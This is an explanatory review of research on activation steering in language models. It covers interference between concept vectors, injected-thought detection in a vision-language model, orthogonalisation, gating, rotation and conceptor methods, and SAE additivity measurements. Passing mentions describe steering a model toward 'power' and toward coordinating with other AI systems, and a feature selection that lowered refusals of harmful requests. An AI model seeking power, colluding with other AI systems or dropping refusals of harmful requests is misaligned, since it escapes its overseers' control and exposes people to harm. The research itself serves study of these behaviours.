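The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and two kinds of pair are little basis for a general rule. The explanation also fits poorly with where the overlap appears, because the vectors are added at earlier layers and the overlap appears at later ones. The overlap grows with the number of tokens a language needs for the same text, so token count may be another cause. If the conciseness score compares the steered reply with an unsteered English one, a language that uses more tokens will score as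 less concise even when the two vectors don't interfere.

The audit offers only mixed support for the idea. Its destructive pairs had the highest average cosine, but the dominant pairs had the lowest, at −0.02, and each of those still lost one trait. An average near zero could also come from large positive and negative cosines that cancel out. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the cosine is useful but insufficient, and that the pairs still need to be tested. To find out whether overlap causes interference, and whether removing it helps, researchers need to change the overlap directly.

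### A steered concept against an image

In ordinary use, a model processes a steered concept together with the user's input. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested this with models that take both images and text. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked it what was in the image, whether a thought had been injected, and what that thought was. The injected thought was a concept direction, such as the one for "airplane", added while the model wrote its answer.

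The researchers tested six models, and only Google's Gemma-3-27B identified injected concepts reliably. They added the concept's direction at layer 37 of 62, scaled to 20% of the activation vector's length. With a blank grey image, the model reported an injection in 44.7% of 150 trials. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the right concept without claiming to see it. It gave false alarms in 3 of 972 trials without an injection, and random directions of the same size produced no reports.

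When the image showed an unrelated object, the model usually named the object correctly, but it reported the injection in only 15.3% of trials and identified the injected concept in 2.7%. The same thing happened with real photographs of 36 kinds of object, where correct identification of the concept fell from 41.7% to 1.9%.

This is a factorial experiment in which one concept comes from steering and the other from the input. The model hardly ever reports an injection when there isn't one, whether or not an object is in view, so the interaction contrast for detection is about 15 − 45, or −30 percentage points. The contrast is also negative in log-odds.

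To find out where in the network the image has this effect, the researchers let the model process the image normally up to a certain layer. From there on, they replaced the activations at all 256 image positions with those from the grey image. The text positions could take information from the real image only below that layer, but they kept what they had already taken.

| What the image positions contain | Injected concept identified |
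|---|---|
| Grey image throughout | 34.7% |
| Object, replaced by grey from layer 5 | 32.7% |
| Object, replaced by grey from layer 15 | 33.3% |
| Object, replaced by grey from layer 25 or later | 0.7% to 2.7% |
| Object throughout | 2.7% |

The text positions must therefore receive the suppressing information between layers 15 and 25, before the injection at layer 37. By then, removing the image no longer helps.

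When the researchers replaced the image at layer 25 or later, however, the model's answers still described the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that the early layers signal that there is something to see, and that the injected concept then takes the place of the missing object. They didn't measure this signal directly, but it would explain why the concept ends up in the wrong part of the answer.

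It would also fit the results when the image and the injection matched, such as when the researchers injected "dog" while showing a dog. The model almost always said it saw the object, but with the injection at layer 37 it also reported the concept as a thought in only about 1% of answers. These trials had no rival concept, so rivalry between two different concepts can't be the whole explanation. Having any object in view seems to be enough to prevent most reports of a thought.

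The suppression depends on the injection layer. At layer 33, the model detected 48.7% of injections with a grey image and 45.3% with an object in view, so the image made little difference. Correct identification was low in both cases, at 8.0% and 8.7%.

The order of the questions also matters. With a grey image and the injection at layer 37, correct identification fell from 34.7% to zero when the prompt asked about the injection before the image. Adding another direction at layer 45, which makes the model more inclined to say yes, raised identification to 38.7%. The concept had therefore been available, but the model had failed to report it. A low score for a steered concept may mean only that the prompt didn't get the model to report it.

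LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, showed the opposite pattern. An unrelated object in view raised correct identification from 6.7% to 16.0%. But the model also reported an injection on 28 of 151 trials without one, so its reports are harder to trust.

An injected concept can also make a model mention something that isn't in the image. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs and injected the concept of an object that wasn't in them. Without the injection, no caption mentioned the object. With the same kind of injection as before, 5% of captions mentioned it, and doubling the strength raised this to 42%. When the researchers instead took the direction from images of the object and added it at the image positions in layer 21, 87% of captions mentioned it.

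For direct questions about whether the object was in the photograph, however, the share of false yes answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%. Injecting an unrelated concept or a random direction had a similar effect.

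## Why do concept directions interfere, and can the interference be removed?

Two steered concepts can interfere at several points between the layer where a researcher adds their vectors and the output text. Their directions may overlap. The model also rescales the activation vector before each block, so adding a second concept can shrink the first one's share of it. The layers in between don't respond in proportion to their input. At the output, raising the probability of one concept's tokens leaves less for the other's. Most proposed remedies address only one or two of these causes.

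### Overlap between the directions

Let u and v be two concept directions of length 1, with a cosine of c between them. Adding a·u + b·v moves the activation along u by a + b·c instead of the intended a. If both strengths are 4 and the cosine is 0.68, the activation moves by 6.7 along each direction. If the cosine is −0.45, it moves by only 2.2 along each.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports similar cosines between real concept vectors, those for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B. The cosine between extraversion and openness was 0.68, and those between neuroticism and the other four traits ranged from −0.41 to −0.55. Three dimensions held 96% of the variation among the five vectors, compared with at most 75% for five equally long vectors at right angles.

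Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine of −0.45 in *ORBIT*, between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B. They also found that some trait vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others at the same layer. A long vector can reverse the effect of a shorter one that it partly opposes. If v were 2.8 times as long as u and their cosine were −0.45, adding both would move the activation along u by 1 − 1.26 = −0.26 times u's length. The model would then express u's concept less than it did without steering.

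Superposition, which leaves concept directions almost at right angles, explains only small overlaps. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The overlaps from 100 active concepts would typically add up to about 0.16. A cosine of 0.68 between two concepts needs another explanation. Either the model's representations of the two concepts share content, or the examples used to compute the vectors mixed the concepts.

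### Rescaling inside the model

Before each attention and feed-forward block, the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length. The block therefore responds to a concept's share of the vector, which depends on everything else in the vector.

Suppose an activation has a length of 10, and a researcher steers it by adding a concept vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The total length is now 14.1, so the concept's share is 10/14.1, or 0.71. Adding a second concept vector of length 10, at right angles to both, raises the total to 17.3. The first concept's share falls by 18%, to 0.58, even though the two concepts don't overlap.

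The original activation, which contains the prompt's content, also falls to a share of 0.58. This may be one reason heavily steered text becomes incoherent. The effect almost disappears with weak steering. If both added vectors have a length of 2, the first concept's share falls only from 0.196 to 0.192.

### Competition for the next token

The model's last step, the softmax, makes the token probabilities add up to 1, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it.

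Suppose ten tokens have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.1. If one concept raises one token's logit by 3, that token's probability rises to 0.69. If a second concept also raises a different token's logit by 3, the two tokens have a probability of 0.42 each, so each concept determines the next token less often than it would alone. This happens even though each concept still has its full effect on the logits, and each favoured token is still 20 times as likely as any of the other eight.

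A reply has many tokens, so two concepts that compete for one word can still both appear in the text. For example, a paragraph can easily express both nervousness and inventiveness. It usually stays in one language, though, because the model continues from what it has already written, and the first few words may determine the language of the rest.

### Nonlinear layers and shared parts

Suppose a neuron outputs nothing until its input exceeds 3, then outputs one unit for each unit of input above 3. If concepts A and B each add 2 to the input, neither activates the neuron alone, but together they produce an output of 1, which looks like cooperation. Now suppose another neuron's output equals its input, up to a maximum of 3. A and B each produce 2 alone, but together they produce 3 instead of 4, which looks like redundancy.

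Concepts can interfere even when their directions are at right angles. In two dimensions, let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and let a neuron take the sum of the two coordinates as its input. The dot product of u and v is zero, but adding either vector to the activation raises the neuron's input by 1. Later layers compute thousands of weighted sums like this one, and a sum that depends on u may well depend on v too.

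Steering towards a whole behaviour can also saturate. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards a trait labelled "power", using multiple-choice questions. The effect peaked when they added about half of the trait's vector and declined beyond that. They report a correlation of 0.87 between this trait's direction and the direction for coordinating with other AI systems. If we take this correlation as the cosine and assume the vectors have equal lengths, adding 0.4 of each moves the activation along the power direction by 0.75 of the power vector's length, which is past the peak, though 0.4 of either vector alone would not reach it.

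### Why right angles don't guarantee independence

If overlap were the only cause of interference, orthogonal vectors would control their concepts separately. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim tested this in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B (*Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, 2026). They steered one Big Five trait at a time, up and then down, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They then repeated the test with vectors made exactly orthogonal.

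The table averages the five traits in each model. It gives the difference between steering up and steering down, ignoring its sign.

| Model | Vectors | Effect on the steered trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect, and removing the overlap between the vectors reduced it only slightly. In Llama-3-8B, for example, steering openness changed neuroticism in the opposite direction by 3.5 points with the original vectors and by 3.0 with the orthogonal ones, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 4.

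Smaller side effects may have shrunk more, since these figures include only the largest one for each steered trait. The judge's scoring may also contribute, because a cheerful, talkative reply could score high on extraversion, openness and agreeableness at once, even if the steering had changed only one of them inside the model. Human ratings would help to check this, but the study has none.

The study shows spillover from one trait to another, which differs from an interaction but still prevents independent control. Kang and colleagues' suggestion that vectors near right angles combine well therefore can't be a general rule. The audit by Zeng and colleagues also found only mixed support for it.

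### Orthogonalising the vectors

The simplest remedy for overlap is to subtract from v its component along u. The remainder, v − c·u, is at right angles to u, so adding it doesn't move the activation along u. However, adding u still moves the activation along the original v by c. Symmetric methods instead adjust all the vectors a little, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which they're processed.

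Subtraction also shortens v to √(1 − c²) of its original length, which is 73% at a cosine of 0.68 and 49% at 0.87. The shorter vector steers more weakly. Rescaling it to full length pushes harder along the remaining direction, which may have less to do with the concept.

This could explain why two studies by the same group report different drawbacks. In their 2025 paper, Bhandari and colleagues wrote that strict orthogonality made traits less dependent on each other but substantially weakened steering. They don't report how much weaker it became. They chose to orthogonalise only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

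In the 2026 study, the orthogonal vectors had a length of 1, and steering mostly kept its strength, but fluency fell. For openness in Llama-3-8B, fluency dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. The higher figures come from the 2025 paper, so differences between the two sets of runs could explain part of the gap.

A chatbot used for therapy should be warm towards patients without agreeing with everything they say, so Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards more warmth and less sycophancy, and measured how often it showed each trait.

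| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised | 51.5 | 42.0 |

The first four rows form a complete factorial experiment. The interaction contrast for warmth is 30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5, or −1.0, so the two vectors combined almost additively. Warmth fell because the sycophancy vector alone removes 35 points of it, while the warmth vector adds only 4.5. This is spillover of the kind seen in the personality study, although Ogasawara and colleagues call it interference. The interaction contrast for sycophancy is +6.0.

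Their method raised warmth by 12 points without increasing sycophancy, but warmth was still 19.5 points below its level without steering. The method represents the activation with one coordinate per concept, changes those coordinates, and converts them back into an activation. This adds a multiple of each changed concept's original vector, so the method uses the same directions as plain addition, and any improvement must come from using them in different amounts.

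Adding the right amount of each direction can compensate for their overlap, but the push required can be large when two concepts are close together. Suppose the cosine between u and v is 0.87 and we want to move the activation by +1 along u and −1 along v. This takes 7.7·u − 7.7·v. The two vectors mostly cancel, but the combined push still has a length of 3.9, nearly four times the length needed to move by 1 along either direction. A push of that size makes rescaling and saturation worse.

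### Four ways to combine two vectors

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several remedies in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their concepts were writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions or the style of a children's book. They first tuned each vector alone to express its trait as strongly as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then combined two vectors in one of four ways:

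- An orthogonalised sum keeps both tuned strengths but removes the second vector's component along the first.
- Separate layers add each tuned vector at a different layer.
- A tuned mean takes the average of the two tuned vectors, which halves each.
- A unit-length mean scales both vectors to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by one shared strength.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for the two traits and for coherence.

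| Method | Qwen, traits | Qwen, coherence | Llama, traits | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

With every method, the traits scored at least 15 points lower than they did alone. The orthogonalised sum and separate layers also produced text that was much less coherent than the tuning had required. This is to be expected, because each vector was already almost as strong as it could be without making the text incoherent. Using separate layers doesn't avoid this, because both vectors are present from the later layer onwards.

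Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding vectors at one layer lets the model balance their effects, while using separate layers amplifies both. Strength could also explain the difference. They set the shared strength for the unit-length mean to about twice the average length of the vectors, so with two concepts, each vector is added at about its natural length. The tuned strengths could be up to about five times that. With four concepts, each vector is added at about half its natural length. Consistent with this, text from the unit-length mean became more coherent as the researchers added concepts, but the traits became weaker. With four concepts, most of the methods no longer produced the traits.

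The comparison doesn't show whether orthogonalising helps, because it doesn't include a plain sum of the same vectors. The orthogonalised sum was also identical to the separate-layers method when two vectors worked best at different layers, so the first two rows partly measure the same thing.

### Gates that steer only some tokens

Two overlapping steering vectors interfere less if they rarely act on the same token. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called MAT-Steer, which trains a steering vector and a gate for each concept. The gate takes in a token's activation and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the vector. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should output a high number at "harmed" and a number near 0 at "the".

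The main goal of training is to make steered activations from bad answers resemble activations from good answers. One penalty discourages the gates from opening on answers that are already good, and a sparsity penalty keeps most gates closed on bad ones. A third penalty, the squared cosine between each pair of vectors, pushes the vectors towards right angles but doesn't guarantee that they become exactly orthogonal.

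The gates worked roughly as intended on 100 toxic and 100 neutral texts. On the toxic texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On the neutral texts, the toxicity gate averaged 0.08 and the others 0.12. A gate of 0.14 cuts spillover to 14% of what it would be with the gate fully open, whatever the cosine between the concept directions. Smaller pushes also cause less rescaling and saturation.

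After steering, MAT-Steer rescales each activation to its original length. This prevents the steered vector from outweighing what later blocks add, but it doesn't restore a concept's lost share, since the next block would have rescaled the vector anyway.

The table compares MAT-Steer with inference-time intervention, a standard method that applies its vectors equally to every token. It shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

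| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Orthogonality accounted for only part of the gain. Accuracy on the truthfulness questions fell by 2.3 points without the orthogonality penalty, 3.9 points without the sparsity penalty and 4.6 points without the penalty that protects good answers. Nguyen and colleagues report these comparisons only for truthfulness, so we can't tell from them which component reduced interference between concepts.

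Each set of questions also tests one concept at a time. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated open-ended replies on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence, and MAT-Steer's average rating was higher than that of inference-time intervention in 72% of comparisons. A reply with a higher average can still score lower on one of the five qualities. The gates and vectors also need retraining whenever the set of concepts changes.

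### Rotating the activation

ORBIT needs no such training. It turns part of the activation towards the chosen concepts and keeps its length fixed. The method works in these steps:

1. For each concept, take the difference-of-means direction and a second direction that captures most of the remaining variation between the examples.
2. Combine the directions for all the chosen concepts into one subspace.
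3. At each new token, check whether the activation points towards or away from each concept. Ignore concepts it already points towards, and give the others more weight the more strongly it opposes them.
4. Add the weighted concept directions to get a single target direction.
5. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace to the target, keep its length, and leave the rest unchanged.

An optional extra push helps concepts that are only weakly present. ORBIT scales the concept directions to length 1 before combining them, so a concept can't dominate just because its vector is long. The rotation also prevents the activation from growing.

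But the concepts then have to share a fixed length. If two have equal weights, the component along each direction is √((1 + c)/2) of that length, where c is the cosine between the directions. This fraction is 0.71 at right angles and 0.52 at a cosine of −0.45, so opposing directions still weaken each other.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of up to three concepts, taken from five tones or five traits, in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that ORBIT steered more strongly and evenly than plain addition in all three models, and produced more coherent text. For plain addition, they used the largest strength that kept the text coherent, so they didn't compare ORBIT against deliberately excessive steering.

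Their main score is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in the concepts, made negative if any concept fails to improve, so it favours balanced gains. Gains of 4 and 1 give a score of 2, while a gain of 8 and a loss of 1 give −2.8. This suits a method meant to produce every concept at once, but a large lead over plain addition may mean only that plain addition more often failed to improve one of them.

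### Training vectors for a steered model

A vector derived from an unsteered model may no longer fit the model's activations once another vector has changed them. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) addresses this by training the vectors in sequence, each on activations that the earlier ones have already shifted. The training of each new vector therefore includes some of the earlier vectors' nonlinear effects.

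The paper reports that success at steering several traits dropped significantly without this step and concludes that interference is the main obstacle. The improvement may depend on keeping the earlier vectors at strengths similar to those used in training.

### Conceptors

The methods so far represent a concept by one direction or a plane. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a matrix called a conceptor, which can cover many directions. They collect activations from examples at both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, and find the main directions in them. Along each direction, the conceptor keeps a fraction

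γ = σ/(σ + 1/α²)

of the activation. Here σ is the average squared size of the examples along that direction, and α is a setting that controls how much the conceptor lets through. With α at 10, a direction with σ = 0.09 keeps 90%, and one with σ = 0.001 keeps 9%.

Conceptors can be combined with logical operations. If a conceptor keeps a fraction γ along a direction, its NOT keeps 1 − γ. If two conceptors have the same main directions, their AND keeps 1/(1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂ − 1) along each one. Two fractions of 0.9 give 0.82, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.10. AND therefore keeps what two concepts have in common, which is different from making a model express both.

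Conceptors make use of overlap instead of removing it, and how useful each operation is depends on how much the concepts' main directions overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentiment and political leaning overlap by about 0.19, so they share little for AND to keep. Low overlap helps NOT, and removing sentiment leaves at least 80% of the structure for political leaning. Views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlap by about 0.50, and the researchers report that AND was informative for that pair.

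Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested different ways to steer sentiment, political leaning and depression, and found that 13% of outputs were broken with conceptors, compared with 58% with methods that add a vector. The figures are some evidence that conceptors disturb the text less, but not that two concepts steered together interfere less.

### Is some of the overlap part of the meaning?

The best remedy for overlap depends on its cause. Examples that mix two unrelated concepts can make them look closely related. Suppose warmth and sycophancy have perpendicular directions of equal strength inside a model. If 80% of the warm examples are also sycophantic and only 20% of the cold ones are, the warmth vector will include the sycophancy direction at 0.6 times its full strength. If the sycophancy examples are mixed to the same degree, the two vectors will have a cosine of 0.88.

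Some of the overlap between warmth and sycophancy may come from the examples used to study them. Ogasawara and colleagues used language models to write the warmth examples, and those models may have made the warm replies more agreeable too. Using equal numbers of examples that are warm only, sycophantic only, both and neither would remove this correlation from the examples. Any overlap that remained would be better evidence that the model itself links the two traits.

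How much the directions overlap also depends on the method used to find them. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted each Big Five score. These directions were nearly at right angles to each other, unlike the difference-of-means vectors in Llama-3-8B.

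The method could account for much of this, though the models and examples also differed. A difference of means includes everything that tends to accompany a trait. Regression captures only what predicts the score, so it can leave out content that several traits share. That shared content may matter for steering. Frising and Balcells found that their directions worked well for detecting personality and shifted answers on forced-choice questions, but had limited influence on open-ended text.

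In the 2026 personality study, fluency fell when the researchers removed the overlap between trait directions, which also suggests that the overlap contained something useful. Bhandari and colleagues argue that a model learns traits together because they occur together in its training text, and that steering openness moves the model along a broader social dimension. Openness and extraversion are also correlated in people.

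Correlated traits can still be separable. Someone can be curious and shy, or warm and willing to disagree, and a model can presumably write as such a person would. Some pairs are harder to separate because the words are related in meaning. An agreeable reply has to be somewhat warm, and calm is close to the opposite of neuroticism. Making those directions orthogonal would change the concepts.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) derives a direction from examples of the desired combination, so the concepts don't have to be separated first. It then measures how much of that direction the single-concept directions explain. This requires new examples for every combination, but the unexplained part shows what a weighted sum of the single-concept directions would miss.

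## Can the effect of many concepts together be predicted from their separate effects?

If the effects of 16 concepts added up, a starting value and one effect per concept, 17 numbers in all, would predict all 65,536 combinations. Letting every pair interact takes another 120 numbers, which is still manageable. Including triples and larger groups takes many more, so it matters how much of a model's response depends on them. Ma and colleagues measured this for SAE features and found that additive predictions worked well when they removed features that were already active, but much less well when they added new directions.

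### Keeping and removing subsets of features

For each prompt, the researchers took the activation vector at one layer and one token position and found the 16 most active SAE features. Each feature contributes its direction multiplied by its activity. They kept the contributions of some of the 16 and subtracted the others from the vector. The rest of the vector stayed the same, including the weaker features and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 gives back the original activation. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered vector and recorded one number, usually the difference between the logits of two answers.

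They did this in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, such as copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact, which gives 18 settings. For each prompt they drew 384 random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability one half. They fitted their predictions to 256 subsets and tested them on the other 128.

The first-order model predicts the response as a constant plus a fixed effect for each kept feature. The pairwise model adds a term for each pair of kept features. The order of an interaction is the number of features it involves.

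Each fitted effect is closer to the average difference a feature makes across many combinations of the others than to the effect that feature has alone. A first-order model can therefore succeed where adding up effects measured one at a time would fail, but it needs measurements of many combinations before it can predict new ones.

### The SAE Additivity Residual

The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) of order r is the share of the response's variance that the best model of order r leaves unexplained. A first-order SAR of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variance. If everything after the altered layer were linear, the first-order SAR would be zero.

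Ma and colleagues proved that this residual consists entirely of higher-order interactions. When each feature has an even chance of staying,

SAR(r) = (1/V) × the sum of (Δ_B)² / 4^|B| over all groups B of more than r features

V is the total variance and |B| is the number of features in the group. For a pair, Δ_B is the interaction contrast averaged over every combination of the other features. For a triple, Δ_B is the average change in a pair's contrast when the third feature is present. Suppose a pair's contrast is +1 without a third feature and −1 with it. The contrast averages to zero, but the change of −2 is a triple interaction, so it still contributes to the first-order SAR.

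With only two features, let a and b be their average effects and I their interaction contrast. The formula becomes

SAR(1) = (I²/16) / (a²/4 + b²/4 + I²/16)

The table applies it to four made-up responses.

| Response | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I | First-order SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
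| Cooperation, from the earlier table | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | +2 | 1/19 |

Either feature alone is enough to produce the OR response, as with redundancy. The best additive model predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, and is off by 0.25 each time. The AND response needs both features, and its best additive model is off by the same amounts in the opposite directions. Both responses have a first-order SAR of 1/3 because the formula squares the contrast, which removes its sign. SAR therefore measures the size of the interaction, and only the sign of the pair term shows whether the joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

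The first-order SAR can be small even when the separate effects predict the joint effect poorly. In the last row, it is only about 0.05, although the joint effect of 6 is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. This is because most of the variance comes from whether each feature is present, which an additive model captures well.

A small SAR guarantees a good ranking. Suppose we draw two subsets at random and use the best first-order model to predict which has the higher response. If the first-order SAR is 0.05, the pairs the model gets wrong account for at most 5% of the squared differences in response between subsets. The model therefore rarely misorders two subsets whose responses differ greatly.

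### How well single effects worked for removal

In all 18 settings, the concepts' separate effects typically explained more than 90% of the variance, and the fitted models ranked the held-out subsets well. The table shows averages across the settings.

| Measure on held-out subsets | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the actual responses | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Wrong about whether removal raised or lowered the response | 9.0% | 5.1% |
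| Loss from choosing the subset predicted to be best, as a share of the range | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Single effects predicted the ranking least well for pronouns in Llama, where the rank correlation was still 0.961. Adding pair effects improved the ranking in every setting. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triple terms gave worse rankings in all 18 settings, so the improvement didn't come just from having more terms to fit.

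A high rank correlation isn't enough for every purpose. In the second row, predictions from single effects had the wrong direction of change for about one subset in eleven. A rank correlation can also be high because two or three features have large effects, even if the predictions miss the interactions among the rest.

Pairs accounted for about 83% of what single effects left unexplained in Mistral's factual recall, but only 28% in Gemma's greater-than comparisons. These shares are rough because fitting 137 coefficients to 256 subsets leaves considerable error. Increasing the number of subsets from 224 to 256 reduced the estimated share still unexplained after including pairs by about a fifth, but hardly changed the rankings.

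The first-order SAR also depends on the layer. The main results come from layers 21 to 24, well past the middle of each model, where few layers remain to combine the features. In Mistral's factual recall, the first-order SAR fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24. It was lower in the later layer in eight of nine such comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

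### Does the SAE find parts that combine simply?

The residuals could be low because the later layers are nearly linear, in which case they would be low however the vector was divided. To check this, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that span the same subspace and have the same total, then removed subsets of the new vectors.

The SAE features had the lower median first-order SAR in all 18 settings. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.02 with SAE features and 0.12 with the mixed vectors. In other settings the advantage was tiny. For Mistral's greater-than comparisons, the medians were 0.065 and 0.066.

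This suggests that SAE features are a better starting point for additive predictions than arbitrary directions. But removing mixed vectors can push a feature above its original activity or below zero, which removing features never does. This is because each mixed vector contains positive amounts of some features and negative amounts of others. When half the mixed vectors are kept, about a third of the features end up outside their normal range, which may explain part of the gap.

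### Combining 16 steering directions

Adding directions gave a much less predictable response. Ma and colleagues used 16 directions published in *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). The CorrSteer method finds the SAE feature at each layer whose activity while the model answers correlates best with correct answers. It then steers with that feature's direction, at a strength equal to the feature's average activity on correct answers.

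Each of the 16 directions belongs to a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, from layer 12 to layer 30. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. They fitted their models to half the combinations and tested them on the other half.

| Measure on held-out combinations | Single effects | With pairs |
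|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with actual accuracy | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Variance left unexplained | 64% | 39% |

Some of the remaining 39% comes from error in fitting 137 coefficients to 512 combinations, not from triples and larger groups. If the leftover variation behaves like noise, this error would inflate the figure by about a third, and the true share would be about 28%. The estimate for single effects is also unstable, since it was 78% instead of 64% in a smaller test with 384 combinations.

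The rank correlation from single effects was 0.31 in physics but 0.87 in engineering, and adding pairs lowered it in four of the 14 subjects. With 100 questions per subject, one changed answer moves accuracy by one percentage point, so small effects are hard to measure.

Using more directions made prediction harder. In the smaller test, the directions' separate effects left 26% of the variance unexplained with six directions and 78% with 16. But when the researchers removed features in Gemma-3 1B, removing 20 instead of six raised the unexplained share only from 2% to 3% for copying and from 5% to 9% for greater-than comparisons.

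### Why removing and adding differ

One reason is that the added directions act at different layers. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations at layer 20, where another direction is added. The removed features were all at one layer and position, so none could affect another's activity there.

The outcome measure also changed from logits to accuracy, which can create interactions just as probabilities do. Suppose two directions each raise the correct option's logit by 2. If that option starts 3 points behind, the model needs both directions to answer correctly (an AND response), but if it starts 1 point behind, either direction is enough (an OR response). Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out some of this, but scoring the same combinations by the correct option's logit would show how much of the difference comes from the change in measure.

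Weak separate effects could also raise the unexplained share, because SAR compares interactions with the total variance. Cho and colleagues tested a version that keeps only features that improve accuracy on validation questions. For MMLU-Pro in Llama-3.1 8B, it kept five of 31 features. Most of the 16 directions in the combination test therefore probably helped little or not at all on their own.

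Choosing features by their separate effects doesn't reliably produce the best combination. In Gemma-2 2B, keeping only the features that passed validation raised accuracy on ambiguous questions about social bias from 62% to 66%. On harmful requests, the same selection lowered the refusal rate from 74% to 66%, but results varied so much between runs that this drop may be due to chance.

Removal has the opposite problem, because it can miss a feature's effect when other features make up for the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's Assistant persona, used steering instead of removal for this reason. Removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers knew it was involved in, because the model could often recover the behaviour from the same information at other tokens. Ma and colleagues removed features at only one position and left the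 weaker ones in place, so any backups at other positions or among the weaker features stayed available in every subset. Their low residuals describe interactions among the 16 strongest features with those backups intact.

Sometimes the joint effect can't be predicted from the single effects. Suppressing three features together put meaningless codes into some of Qwen3-1.7B's recipes and instructions, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of them at the same strength left such text intact. They suppressed the features by pushing against their directions, which can go further than removing them, so the result doesn't contradict the low residuals for removing active features.

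### Two cues about the same user

Concepts may also combine differently in a model's activations than in its output. In Yan and colleagues' film-recommendation study, two kinds of hint about a user together shifted the recommendations by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate shifts. The researchers also examined how the hints combined inside the model.

For each conversation, they subtracted the activation in a neutral version from the activation in the version with hints. This gave one vector for each kind of hint and one for both together. They then fitted a weighted sum of the two single-hint vectors to the joint vector.

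On average, the difference between this weighted sum and the joint vector was about 35% as long as the joint vector. Using only the better of the two single-hint vectors raised this to about 56%. In squared length, which is comparable to a share of variance, these figures are roughly 13% and 31%. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, whereas exact addition would give weights of 1.

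Yan and colleagues conclude that the model represents both hints instead of dropping one. The size of the improvement from fitting two vectors instead of one supports this. Finding an improvement in all 6,185 cases adds no support, because a second vector can never make such a fit worse.

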